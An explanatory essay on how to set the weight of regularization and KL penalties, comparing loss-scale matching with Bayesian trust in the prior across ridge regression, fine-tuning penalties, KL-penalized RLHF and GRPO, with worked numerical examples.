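# Should Regularization Strength Track Loss Magnitudes or Trust in the Prior?

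## Terms that pull a model towards a prior, and the number that weights them

A statistical model or neural network usually learns by minimizing an objective that measures how badly it fits its training data. Regularization adds a second term to the objective. In many methods, this term measures how far the model has moved from a default, which may be a vector of zeros, the weights of a previously trained network, or the behaviour of a language model before fine-tuning. Someone has to choose the weight on this term.

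The general form is

objective(θ) = L(θ) + λ · A(θ, θ₀)

θ is the model's parameters. L is the task loss, which measures fit to the data, or a negated reward. A is the prior-anchoring term, which pulls towards the reference θ₀. The weight λ multiplies A, and is usually written β for penalties on a policy's behaviour. At λ = 0 the solution depends only on the data, and as λ grows without limit the solution approaches the reference.

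Some researchers pick a value in between that brings the two terms to a comparable size. Others base it on how much the reference deserves trust, meaning how close to it the right answer probably lies, given how reliable the data or the reward is. These two methods may not give the same value.

### Three versions of the objective

Ridge regression, the simplest case, fits a linear model with a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls them towards a reference of zero. The textbook chapter *Weight Decay* demonstrates this with 200 inputs, 20 training examples, and true coefficients that all equal 0.01. Without the penalty, the absolute values of the fitted coefficients add up to about 161, compared with a true total of 2. With λ = 3, they add up to 3.9, and the error on new data falls although the training error rises.

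Zero is a convenient reference point that need not reflect any belief about the coefficients. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, call the ridge penalty "a statement of ignorance, not of knowledge". They replaced the zeros with coefficients suggested by large language models and tested the fitted models on populations that differed from the training population. The new reference helped on four of five datasets, cutting squared error by up to 7.9%. They traced the gain to the prior's information about each input, rather than to pulling towards an arbitrary non-zero point, through control runs that shuffled the coefficients among the inputs or flipped their signs at random.

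The algebra hardly changes when the reference moves. *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (2020) gives the solution for any target w₀ as

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹(XᵀY + λw₀)

where X holds the inputs, Y the outcomes and I is the identity matrix. Setting w₀ to zero gives back ordinary ridge regression. "Shrinkage", the traditional word for all this, then becomes misleading: as Langseth and colleagues note, a target further from the origin than the unpenalized fit makes the coefficients grow. The pull reduces bias only if the target lies closer to the truth than the unpenalized estimate does.

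When a neural network's training starts from an existing model, that model's weights are an obvious non-zero target. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that common practice was inconsistent, because engineers started from pretrained weights and then applied a penalty that pulled those weights towards zero. Their alternative, L²-SP (SP for "starting point"), is α/2 times the squared distance from the pretrained weights, with α in the role of λ. The last layer is usually new and has no pretrained counterpart, so it keeps a penalty towards zero with a separate coefficient. In their image-classification experiments, every penalty based on distance from the pretrained weights beat the standard one. Cross-validation, which scores candidate values on held-out parts of the training data, selected the same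 coefficient for the new layer each time (0.01), while the best α differed between experiments.

Penalties of this kind remain in use, and a stronger pull is not necessarily safer. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies how a student model picks up a teacher model's bias from data that seem unrelated to it. The penalties apply to the distance from the pretrained weights in full fine-tuning, and to the adapter itself when training an adapter (a small set of added weights). Without a penalty, large adapters barely acquired the bias from 10,000 examples. With a tuned penalty, they acquired it about as strongly as, or more strongly than, a much smaller adapter trained without one.

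The third version comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy (here a language model) learns to choose outputs that earn reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a reward model on human comparisons of texts, then tuned GPT-2 to maximize the reward model's score minus β times the KL divergence between the tuned policy and the original model. They used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model was still valid. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

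Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, in theory, the best policy without the penalty puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They interpret β as setting how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the reference.

Most systems that learn from human feedback still used a KL penalty in 2026, according to Lambert in *Regularization*. Several recent recipes for training agents have dropped it, including those for GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 10*. Lambert also reports there that in one recipe for terminal agents, a small KL penalty made collapse less severe but lowered reward, so the final version set β to 0. Some pull towards the base policy may remain in such runs. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville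 (2026) observe in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that training starts at the base policy and rarely runs to convergence, which tends to keep the policy close to its starting point anyway.

### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is the average, over outcomes drawn from p, of the logarithm of p's probability divided by q's:

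KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Take a reference model q that gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2, and a tuned policy p that gives each with probability 0.5. Then

KL(p‖q) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 ≈ 0.22 nats

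Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.19 nats, so the order matters and the divergence is not strictly a distance. Penalties on policies normally put the policy first, which gives a large penalty when the policy favours outputs that are very unlikely under the reference. No one can sum over all possible texts, so programs estimate the divergence by sampling outputs from the policy and averaging the difference between their log-probabilities under the policy and the reference.

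### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a fixed prompt, the KL-penalized objective asks for the policy p that maximizes the expected reward minus β · KL(p‖q). Its solution has a simple form, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimizing

Σ p(y) · [ ln( p(y) / q(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

Now define a new distribution t by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and renormalizing:

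t(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ q(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Substituting t into the sum leaves KL(p‖t) − ln Z. The ln Z term does not depend on p, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero exactly when p equals t, so t is the best policy. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference".

Suppose that in the two-answer example A earns a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1. With β = 1, B's share of 0.2 becomes 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 before renormalizing, and A's stays at 0.8. The best policy therefore chooses B about 40% of the time and is 0.11 nats from the reference. With β = 10 it chooses B 21.6% of the time, barely more than the reference's 20%. With β = 0.1 it chooses B 99.98% of the time and is 1.61 nats from the reference, close to the maximum possible in this example.

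The tilt multiplies the reference probability, so an output with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward. Two outputs with equal reward keep the probability ratio they had under the reference, at every β. Nicolicioiu and colleagues checked this in a toy problem with 100 actions, where two separate blocks of 25 earned reward. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm kept some probability on both blocks for every β above zero.

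### What happens when the task loss changes units

Multiply the task loss by 10 and leave the weight alone. The objective becomes

10L + λA = 10 · ( L + (λ/10) · A )

The factor outside the brackets does not move the minimum, so the solution is the one that λ/10, the effective weight, would have given in the old units. Multiplying λ by 10 as well restores the old solution.

In the two-answer example, raising the reward for answer B from 1 to 10 at β = 1 moves the best policy from choosing B 40% of the time to choosing it 99.98% of the time. Raising β to 10 restores the 40%. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different policies because their scores differ in size, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

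*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) describes a reinforcement-learning method that rewards a policy for randomness, which amounts to a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution. When the environment's rewards were small, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to exploit them. The best reward scale varied between environments, so it had to be tuned for each one.

Differences in scale are also easy to miss. *Weight Decay* averages half the squared error over the examples, while Langseth and colleagues sum the full squared errors. Both multiply half the squared coefficients by λ. With 20 examples, the demonstration's λ of 3 would have to become 120 under the other convention to give the same fit, even though the prior belief about the coefficients is the same.

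This argument for matching scales is good, though limited. A weight that depends on whether someone used a sum or an average is hard to reuse across projects. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the original language model to keep its scale consistent across training.

But the correction only restores the solution that the old weight gave. If λ was ten times too small before the change of units, 10λ is still ten times too small afterward. Normalizing also doesn't account for how much the reward can be trusted. A reward model trained on careful human judgments and one trained on coin flips can both have variance 1, and the same β then lets both shift the policy by about the same amount. Anyone who trusted the first more would want a larger β for the second, but couldn't tell that from the variance.

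### A running example

A problem with one unknown is enough to compare the rules. Let the unknown, μ, have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is measured four times, with Gaussian noise of known standard deviation 2. The measurements average 3, and their squared deviations from that average sum to 12 (for example, the values could be 2, 2, 2 and 6).

Take half the sum of squared errors as the task loss and half the squared distance from the prior mean as the anchoring term:

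L(μ) = ½ Σ (xᵢ − μ)² = 6 + 2(μ − 3)²

A(μ) = ½ μ²

Any effective weight for the example refers to these original units. The data alone would put μ at 3, the prior alone would put it at 0, and each choice of λ gives a point in between. The constant 6 cannot shift the minimum for any fixed λ, but it does affect any rule that depends on the size of the loss. Neither formula contains the noise standard deviation of 2 or the prior standard deviation of 1, so these can affect the answer only through λ, and Bayes' rule gives a definite value for it.

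### The rules for setting the weight

Practice is unsettled. Early work on language models used controllers, which adjust β during training, but Lambert describes a return since then to a small fixed β, or to none. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) still uses a controller to hold the divergence at 0.15, because the same β produced different divergences at different model sizes. Statisticians have long had another option, empirical Bayes, which *Think before you shrink* (2023) describes as choosing the penalty that maximizes the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior.

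| Rule | Signal it uses | Quantity it holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient | None during training | The weight itself |
| KL controller | Measured KL divergence from the reference | The KL budget |
| Gradient-norm matching | Gradient norms of the two terms | The ratio of the weighted gradient norms |
| Loss-magnitude scaling | Current or average size of each term | The ratio of the weighted terms |
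| Learned uncertainty weights | Size of each loss, through a trainable noise parameter | The weighted size of each loss, once the noise parameter settles |
| Estimation from data | Marginal likelihood or error on held-out data | No training quantity; the weight goes where the criterion is best |
| Reliability of the reward | Estimated error of the reward | The ratio of the weight to that error |

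## What the weight says about trust in the prior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each candidate value by the probability of the data given that value. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum of a data term and a prior term, as in a regularized objective. If both distributions are Gaussian, their variances determine the weight.

### A ratio of two variances

Write σ for the standard deviation of the noise and τ for the standard deviation of the prior. Apart from constants, the negative logarithm of the posterior (the distribution of μ given the data) is

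(1/2σ²) · Σ (xᵢ − μ)² + (1/2τ²) · μ²

Multiplying everything by σ² does not move the minimum, and gives

½ Σ (xᵢ − μ)² + (σ²/τ²) · ½ μ²

This is L(μ) + λ · A(μ) with

λ = σ²/τ²

So the weight is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Noisier measurements raise it and a vaguer prior lowers it, but the size of the loss during training does not affect it. Ting (2026), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, derives the same ratio for linear regression with any number of coefficients. With a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, the penalty uses absolute values instead of squares, and Ting's weight becomes twice the noise variance divided by the prior's scale, when the task loss is the sum of squared errors without a factor of 1/2.

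In the running example, σ² is 4 and τ² is 1, so λ = 4. The minimum lies where 4(μ − 3) + 4μ = 0, which gives an estimate of 1.5. This is halfway between the prior mean of 0 and the data mean of 3 because the average of four measurements has a variance of 4/4 = 1, the same as the prior variance.

We can also read λ as a number of observations. Four imaginary measurements of exactly 0 would add ½ · 4 · μ² to the task loss, which is the same as adding 4A(μ), so at λ = 4 the prior counts as much as four measurements. People may find this easier to argue about than a variance. For example, an engineer who would side with ten measurements against the prior has accepted a λ below 10.

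A value for τ also needs units. The University of Pittsburgh's *Lecture 11 — Regularization* (2025) considers predicting the distance of a home run from air pressure, launch speed and wind speed. A prior standard deviation of 1 might strongly restrict the coefficient for wind speed but not restrict the coefficient for air pressure at all, because wind speed is typically about 5 mph and air pressure is about 100,000 pascals. A single λ for all the coefficients assumes a single τ, so it makes sense only when the inputs share a scale.

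The lecture therefore standardizes the inputs and the outcome and works out what each τ would allow. At τ = 10, a change of two standard deviations in one input could plausibly move the average outcome by 40 of its own standard deviations, which is rarely credible. But τ can also be too small. In a demonstration with data from a noisy quadratic curve, τ = 0.04 made even the correct quadratic model nearly constant.

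### The same prior with more data

Suppose there are 400 independent measurements instead of four, and they still average 3. The noise and the prior are unchanged, so λ is still 4. The minimum is where 400(μ − 3) + 4μ = 0, at about 2.97. The posterior standard deviation of μ falls from 0.71 to 0.10.

The prior now counts for four measurements out of 404, so it has almost no influence, although nobody trusts it any less. Under Bayes' rule, the relative sizes of the two terms also change. At the solution, the weighted anchoring term λA is 43% as large as the task loss with four measurements, and 3% as large with 400 that scatter like the first four.

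This assumes the measurements are independent. Entering each of the original four measurements 100 times also produces 400 rows and an estimate of 2.97, but it adds no information, so the right estimate is still 1.5. Sentences from one document or frames from one video fall between independent measurements and exact copies, so summing their losses overstates the evidence.

### Averaged losses

Training code usually averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it. Dividing the whole objective by the number of examples n gives L/n + (λ/n) · A, so the weight on the anchoring term has to become

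λ/n = σ²/(nτ²)

In the running example this is 1 for four measurements and 0.01 for 400. It is a mistake to tune the weight on a small dataset and keep it for a larger one. With the weight left at 1, the 400 measurements give (μ − 3) + μ = 0, and the estimate is 1.5 again, as if there were only four. A million measurements averaging 3 would also give 1.5.

In the original units, the effective weight has risen from 4 to 400, although nobody decided to trust the prior that much. Bayes' rule would give that weight only if the standard deviation of the noise were 20 instead of 2, or the standard deviation of the prior were 0.1 instead of 1. Under that narrower prior, the data's average would lie 30 standard deviations from the prior mean.

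Averaging the loss is harmless as long as the weight is corrected for it, and it keeps gradients at a similar size as the dataset grows. The n in the formula is the size of the whole training set, even when the program computes the loss on small batches, because each batch average estimates the average over the whole set.

Classifiers and language models usually minimize cross-entropy, which is already a negative log-likelihood (the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed data), so the penalty weight doesn't depend on a noise variance. For a penalty of half the squared distance from the pretrained parameters, the weight that matches a prior with standard deviation τ is 1/τ² if the loss is summed over n examples and 1/(nτ²) if it is averaged. With an averaged loss, a weight of 0.01 corresponds to τ = 0.1 for each parameter over 10,000 examples and τ = 0.01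 over a million. An engineer who keeps the weight at 0.01 when moving from the smaller dataset to the larger one is therefore assuming, probably unintentionally, that the right parameters lie ten times closer to the pretrained ones.

### Losses without a probability model

Everything so far relied on a model of the noise. Often there isn't one. Someone may want the median of a population and choose the absolute error as the loss, without claiming to know how the data arose. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, proposed a way to update a prior in such cases:

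posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · exp(−loss(θ, data))

When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, exp(−loss) is the likelihood, and this is the ordinary Bayes' rule.

Their argument treats the choice of a posterior as a decision. A candidate distribution ν over θ pays for its average loss on the data and also for its distance from the prior. They then require coherence: updating on one observation and then on another must give the same result as updating on both together. Within a broad family of divergences, they prove that only the KL divergence meets this requirement. The best ν is then the one that minimizes

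average loss under ν + KL(ν‖prior)

and its solution is the formula above. It is easy to check that the formula is coherent. The first update multiplies the prior by exp(−loss₁), the second multiplies the result by exp(−loss₂), and the exponents add up.

Averaged losses fail this test. In the running example with an averaged loss and a weight of 1, updating on all 400 measurements together gives 1.5, but splitting them into 100 batches of four that each average 3, and using each posterior as the next prior, gives 2.97.

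Coherence does not settle how strongly the loss should count, however. Doubling the loss leaves its minimum where it was, but squares the factor exp(−loss) and so pulls the posterior further from the prior. Bissiri and colleagues acknowledge this. With a general loss, they write, the weight of the data relative to the prior looks arbitrary, because the analyst is free to multiply either part by any factor. The update therefore needs a loss scale η:

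posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · exp(−η · loss(θ, data))

Statisticians often call η the learning rate. In the running example, the peak of this distribution minimizes L + λA with λ = 1/(ητ²), so η = 1/4 gives the Bayesian estimate of 1.5. Leaving out η and using exp(−L) would give 2.4.

In *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017) explain that the posterior is too narrow and overstates the information in the data if η is too large, and that the prior keeps too much influence if η is too small. They considered the choice of η an open problem and proposed a bootstrap method for it.

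Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to choose η but don't insist on any of them. One is to ask how many earlier observations the prior is worth, which is four in the running example. Another is to set η so that the two penalties have the same expected size before any data arrive. In the running example, half the squared error of a single measurement around the true mean has an expected value of 2, and the prior penalty ½μ² has an expected value of ½, so η must be 1/4, which is the Bayesian value.

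A rule that matches scales can give the right weight here because the sizes it matches come from σ and τ. The current value of a training loss, however, also depends on how many examples the program summed and how badly the model still fits. Matching scales fails for a flat prior, whose penalty is zero everywhere, and Bissiri and colleagues advise against using the rule there.

### Belief posteriors and decision posteriors

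Bissiri and colleagues regard the result of their update as a valid statement of belief about θ for any loss. McAlinn and Takanashi disagree in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026). They prove that the update is ordinary Bayesian conditioning if and only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the data. The constant 6 in the running example's task loss is such a term.

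When the condition holds, they call the result a belief posterior. It gives the probability that someone with this prior and this model of the data should assign to each value of θ. Otherwise they call it a decision posterior, a rule for choosing θ at random with certain probabilities. The "prior" is then a baseline rule, which may represent a default action or a preference for simplicity rather than anyone's belief.

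The probability model fixes the scale of the loss in a belief posterior, but nothing outside the decision fixes it in a decision posterior. McAlinn and Takanashi treat η as part of the decision's specification, along with the loss and the baseline.

They also give a test. For each θ, add up exp(−η · loss) over every dataset that could have occurred:

C(θ) = ∫ exp(−η · loss(θ, x)) dx

If C(θ) is finite and the same for every θ, dividing by it turns exp(−η · loss) into a proper probability distribution over data, and the update is Bayesian. If C(θ) varies with θ, no likelihood can produce the same update.

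Half the squared error passes the test, because for one measurement C(μ) = √(2π/η) for every μ. Absolute error also passes, with C = 2/η, because it is the negative log-likelihood of Laplace noise. The analyst who wanted only a median has therefore implicitly adopted a noise model. Capped squared error, which some analysts use to limit the influence of outliers, fails because exp(−η · loss) stays at a constant positive value beyond the cap, which makes the integral infinite.

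McAlinn and Takanashi's example of a failure concerns an unknown scale σ. The loss is the sum of yᵢ²/(2σ²), which looks like a Gaussian log-likelihood but lacks the n · ln σ term. For one observation, C(σ) = σ · √(2π/η), which grows with σ. If that observation is y = 1, the loss falls from 0.5 at σ = 1 to 0.005 at σ = 10 and keeps falling as σ grows, so only the prior stops the estimate of σ from growing without bound. With the logarithm included, the loss rises from 0.5 to 2.31 over the same range, and its minimum is at σ = 1.

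The test can show that a weight corresponds to some possible belief, but not whether anyone should hold that belief. Squared error passes for every positive η, because each η corresponds to a noise variance of 1/η. At η = 1, the update is a valid posterior for someone who believes the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but in the running example the standard deviation is 2.

A prior, like a loss, can lack a fixed scale. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, work in possibility theory, which describes uncertainty with functions that peak at 1 rather than with probabilities that sum to 1. They argue that a loss has no intrinsic scale in this theory, so the modeller has to supply its strength. In their account, a prior that comes directly from someone's knowledge or from a genuine statistical model gets its scale from that source, but if the prior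 is really a penalty added as a regularizer, its strength is as free as η.

This is common in practice. An engineer who adds weight decay because it usually helps has no particular τ in mind. A τ computed from the weight afterwards may help check whether the setting is sensible, but it doesn't show what the engineer believed.

### The Bayesian reading of the KL penalty

Korbak and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in Bayesian terms. The reference model q is the prior over texts, and the reward supplies the evidence. The best policy is the reference model tilted by the reward, so it looks like a posterior with exp(r/β) as the likelihood. In the notation above, η = 1/β. On this view, reinforcement learning approximates that posterior with a neural network.

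This reading is still common. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, calls the best policy a generalized Bayes update, with a "pseudo-likelihood" proportional to exp(r/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for an agent's whole sequence of states, with β kept throughout. The proof holds for every positive β, so it gives no reason to prefer one value over another.

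β can follow from a belief if we treat exp(r) as a probability. Korbak and colleagues do this in an appendix by assuming that the reward r is never positive, which keeps exp(r) between 0 and 1. In their example, r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. Conditioning the reference model on the text being inoffensive then gives exactly the KL-penalized solution with β = 1.

The two-answer example, where the reference favours A over B by 0.8 to 0.2, shows why β should be 1 here. Suppose a reliable classifier puts the chance of being inoffensive at 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B. At β = 1, the best policy chooses B 43% of the time, the same share someone would get by sampling from the reference and throwing away the offensive answers. At β = 0.5, it chooses B 69% of the time, the share that would remain if every answer had to pass two independent checks, although there was only one.

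For a strict ban, β makes no difference. Forbidden texts have a reward of minus infinity and all others have a reward of 0, so exp(r/β) is 0 or 1 whatever β is.

*SymCircuit* (2026) trains a policy to propose structures for probabilistic circuits, which are models that allow exact calculation of many probabilities. The reward is the log-likelihood of the data under a proposed structure, divided by the number of data points N. A KL weight of 1/N then gives the exact Bayesian posterior over structures. This is the same correction for averaged losses, applied to a reinforcement-learning problem. A weight of 1 would treat the entire dataset as a single observation.

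Even so, *SymCircuit* describes a broader policy than the Bayesian posterior as appropriate for exploration during training. Its prior is a policy trained to imitate the output of an older structure-learning algorithm. The posterior is exact relative to that prior, which may not match what anyone believes about good structures.

Most reward models for language learn a score that is higher for texts people are likely to prefer, rather than the log-probability of an event like "inoffensive". We can still force such a score into the Bayesian form by subtracting a constant so that no reward is positive. For example, if the rewards for A and B are 0 and 1, subtracting 1 from both makes them −1 and 0 and leaves the policy unchanged. We can then treat exp(r/β) as the probability that an imaginary judge accepts the answer.

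| β | Chance that the judge accepts A | Chance that the judge accepts B | Share of B under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 | 21.6% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 1 | 99.98% |

Every β corresponds to some judge. Treating β as a belief requires a reason to think that one of these judges is the right one, and the reward model doesn't provide that reason. Korbak and colleagues remark that β "can be absorbed into r", but this helps only if r has a meaningful scale.

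Reward scores often start out with a unit, because developers commonly train reward models so that the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a labeller prefers one text to the other. A difference of 1 then means that labellers choose the higher-scoring text about 73% of the time. But these log-odds describe how labellers compare texts, not the probability that a text is acceptable or correct, which Korbak and colleagues' derivation uses. Normalizing the scores to a variance of 1, as Ziegler and colleagues did, removes the log-odds unit as well.

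A belief should also respond to the amount of evidence. If a developer collects 100 times as many human comparisons, the reward model becomes more accurate, but the differences between its scores do not grow a hundredfold. At a fixed β, the policy therefore ends up about as far from the reference as before. If the policy represented a belief about which answer people like best, it would become more concentrated, as the posterior in the running example did when it narrowed from 0.71 to 0.10. The fixed β behaves more like the averaged loss with its weight left at 1.

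The reference model is also an awkward prior. The probability it assigns to a text is the chance that it would generate that exact text, which is a poor guide to how likely the text is to be the right answer. A correct ten-page proof, for example, has a tiny probability because it is long and there are many other ways to write it.

As a preference, β is the smallest reward a developer will accept for each additional nat of divergence from the reference. At the best policy, moving slightly further from the reference gains β units of reward per nat. A developer who sets β = 1 is willing to move away only while each further nat brings at least one unit of reward. Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks fit this description well, because the penalty there stood in for coherence, which the labellers did not judge.

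Developers also use the penalty to keep training stable. In the recipe for terminal agents that Lambert describes, the developers dropped the penalty after weighing stability against reward. They did not need to judge how close the right behaviour is to the reference model's. A β chosen this way also depends on the rest of the training setup. Fan points out that practical algorithms optimize approximations to the KL-penalized objective, and does not claim that they reach the tilted reference exactly. The final policy may therefore depend on step size and run length as well as on β.

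For a learned score, then, β seems to be mostly a preference, adjusted for convenience. Belief comes in informally, when a developer who doubts the reward model picks a larger β. Korbak and colleagues list limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, among the weaknesses of their account.

### Defending a weight without a likelihood

A defender of the KL penalty can accept all of this and reply that a preference is a legitimate reason for a weight. McAlinn and Takanashi supply an argument for that position.

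Someone who ranks decision rules only by expected loss never needs to randomize, because the single best action does at least as well as any mixture. Korbak and colleagues' result about policies trained without a penalty is the equivalent for language models. Anyone who wants a policy that spreads probability over several actions must care about something besides expected reward, and a penalty for departing from a default rule is one way to express that.

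The penalty could take many forms, which McAlinn and Takanashi narrow down with a separability condition. If a problem has two independent parts, with separate losses and baselines, the best rule for one part should not depend on the other. Among f-divergences, a large family of measures that compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities, only the KL divergence, up to a constant factor, satisfies this condition.

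Suppose that for each of two unrelated prompts, the reference splits its probability 0.8 to 0.2 between two answers, and the tuned policy splits it 0.5 to 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.22 nats for each prompt and 0.45 for the pair, which is the sum apart from rounding. The chi-squared divergence, another member of the family, is 0.56 for each prompt but 1.44 for the pair, well over twice as much. With chi-squared, a change on one prompt would therefore affect the penalty for a change on the other, even though the prompts are unrelated.

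McAlinn and Takanashi add some regularity conditions and show that the best rule is the baseline times exp(−η · loss). For a language model, that is the reward-tilted reference with η = 1/β. So the formula that Korbak and colleagues derived from Bayes' rule also follows from assumptions about preferences, and this derivation doesn't require the reward to be a log-probability.

The argument assumes that some positive η exists but doesn't determine its value. Two developers with the same reward model could choose β = 0.1 and β = 10, and both would satisfy every condition. The argument also assumes separability, which is plausible for unrelated prompts, but McAlinn and Takanashi warn that it may fail under global constraints, with ranking losses, or when the data depend on one another. A developer who wants ten answers to the same prompt to differ faces this problem, because the value of each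 answer depends on the other nine. In that case, the KL penalty is one reasonable choice among several.

Since the conditions do not determine η, McAlinn and Takanashi ask analysts to report the loss with its units, the value of η, the procedure that selected it, and whether the result is meant to be a belief or a decision rule. For a KL-penalized language model, this would mean publishing the scale of the reward alongside β. Without that scale, a reader cannot tell whether β = 0.1 is a strong or weak penalty.

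A decision-theoretic weight can still reflect trust. A developer who suspects that the reward model is wrong can demand more reward for each nat of divergence from the reference as a precaution, without claiming to have computed a posterior. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) goes further by putting the adjustable weight on the reward instead of the penalty and letting it fall to zero or below when the reward model may be badly misaligned with the intended goal. At zero, the best policy is the reference, and below zero it favours the answers that the reward model scores lowest.

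## Fixed coefficients

The simplest rule is to choose β before training and keep it fixed. The penalty is then always β units of reward per nat of divergence. But the scale of the reward and the divergence of a typical response can both change, and the same β then has a different effect.

In the running example, changing the unit of measurement doesn't change the estimated length. If λ stays at 4 and the measurements are in centimetres instead of metres, the average becomes 300, both squared terms grow by a factor of 10,000, and the estimate is 150 centimetres, which equals the original 1.5 metres. A fixed coefficient on a KL penalty doesn't have this property, because the penalty is measured in nats and doesn't rescale when the units of the reward change.

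In the example, a fixed λ no longer matches Bayes' rule if the measurements get noisier. If a new instrument's noise has a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, Bayes' rule raises λ to 16 and moves the estimate from 1.5 to 0.6, but a fixed λ leaves the estimate at 1.5.

### Longer responses

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a response's divergence is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. If a tuned policy diverges from the reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total is 1 nat over 100 tokens and 10 nats over 1,000. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 for the short response and 0.5 for the long one. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the penalty cancels half of it for the long response, even though the average divergence per token is the same in both.

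Averaging the divergence over the tokens removes this effect and gives both responses a penalty of 0.0005. But averaging is the same as dividing β by the length of the response, so each nat counts 100 times less in the short response and 1,000 times less in the long one.

It also matters whether the program divides the reward by the response length, as well as the penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. This objective divides both parts by the length, so long responses count for less in each update, but the ratio between the reward and the penalty stays the same. A program that averages only the penalty changes that ratio. The sample code in Lambert's lecture sums the log-ratios over the tokens. A reader who sees "β = 0.05"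 in a paper needs to know which of these conventions the program follows.

### Penalties in the reward and penalties in the loss

A program can apply the penalty to either the reward or the loss. To apply it to the reward, the program subtracts β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference before the learning algorithm uses the reward. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes this as common. To apply it to the loss, the program adds a separate penalty for each token and leaves the reward unchanged. According to Lambert, the open-source training library open-instruct uses this second method.

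In the two-answer example, it makes no difference whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss if the program uses exact divergences, because each answer is a single choice. The placement matters in longer texts, because an early token affects which tokens come next, and some of those may take the policy far from the reference. With the penalty in the reward, the update to the early token can account for those later divergences. Yao and colleagues show that a separate loss term for each token accounts only for the divergence at that token. With the same β, it therefore puts less pressure on early choices that lead to large departures later.

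The choice of KL estimator adds another difference. Penalties in the loss often use the k3 estimator, u − ln u − 1, where u is the reference's probability for a token divided by the policy's. Averaged over tokens sampled from the policy, k3 is exactly the KL divergence of the policy from the reference, but its average gradient is the gradient of the opposite divergence, of the reference from the policy. So a program can log one divergence and penalize the other, with the same β on both.

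### How GRPO changes the weight from prompt to prompt

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores them. It subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the result as its advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the token's probability. The KL penalty is usually added to the loss rather than to the scores, so this division does not affect it.

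Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p. The standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1−p)). For that prompt, the balance between the two terms is

reward / √(p(1−p)) − β · KL

Multiplying both terms by √(p(1−p)) puts the reward back in its original units:

reward − β√(p(1−p)) · KL

The effective weight for the prompt is therefore β√(p(1−p)).

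| Pass rate p | Effective weight | Effective weight at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10β | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.30β | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.50β | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.30β | 0.015 |
| 0.99 | 0.10β | 0.005 |

Nobody chose these weights to reflect trust in the reference. Early in training, when the policy is still close to the reference, the weight is as low on prompts the reference nearly always gets right (p = 0.99) as on prompts it fails 99 times in 100 (p = 0.01). Low trust in the reference might justify the low weight only at p = 0.01.

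The division puts scores on a common scale, so that scores of 100, 0 and −100 push the policy no harder than scores of 1, 0 and −1, an example from *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026). Kaddour also points out a drawback of standardizing. If one answer scores 0.001 and the rest score 0, the standardized scores are the same as if the best answer had scored 1. A negligible difference in reward then counts as much against the penalty as a large one, and the penalty's effective weight relative to the original reward is 1,000 times smaller.

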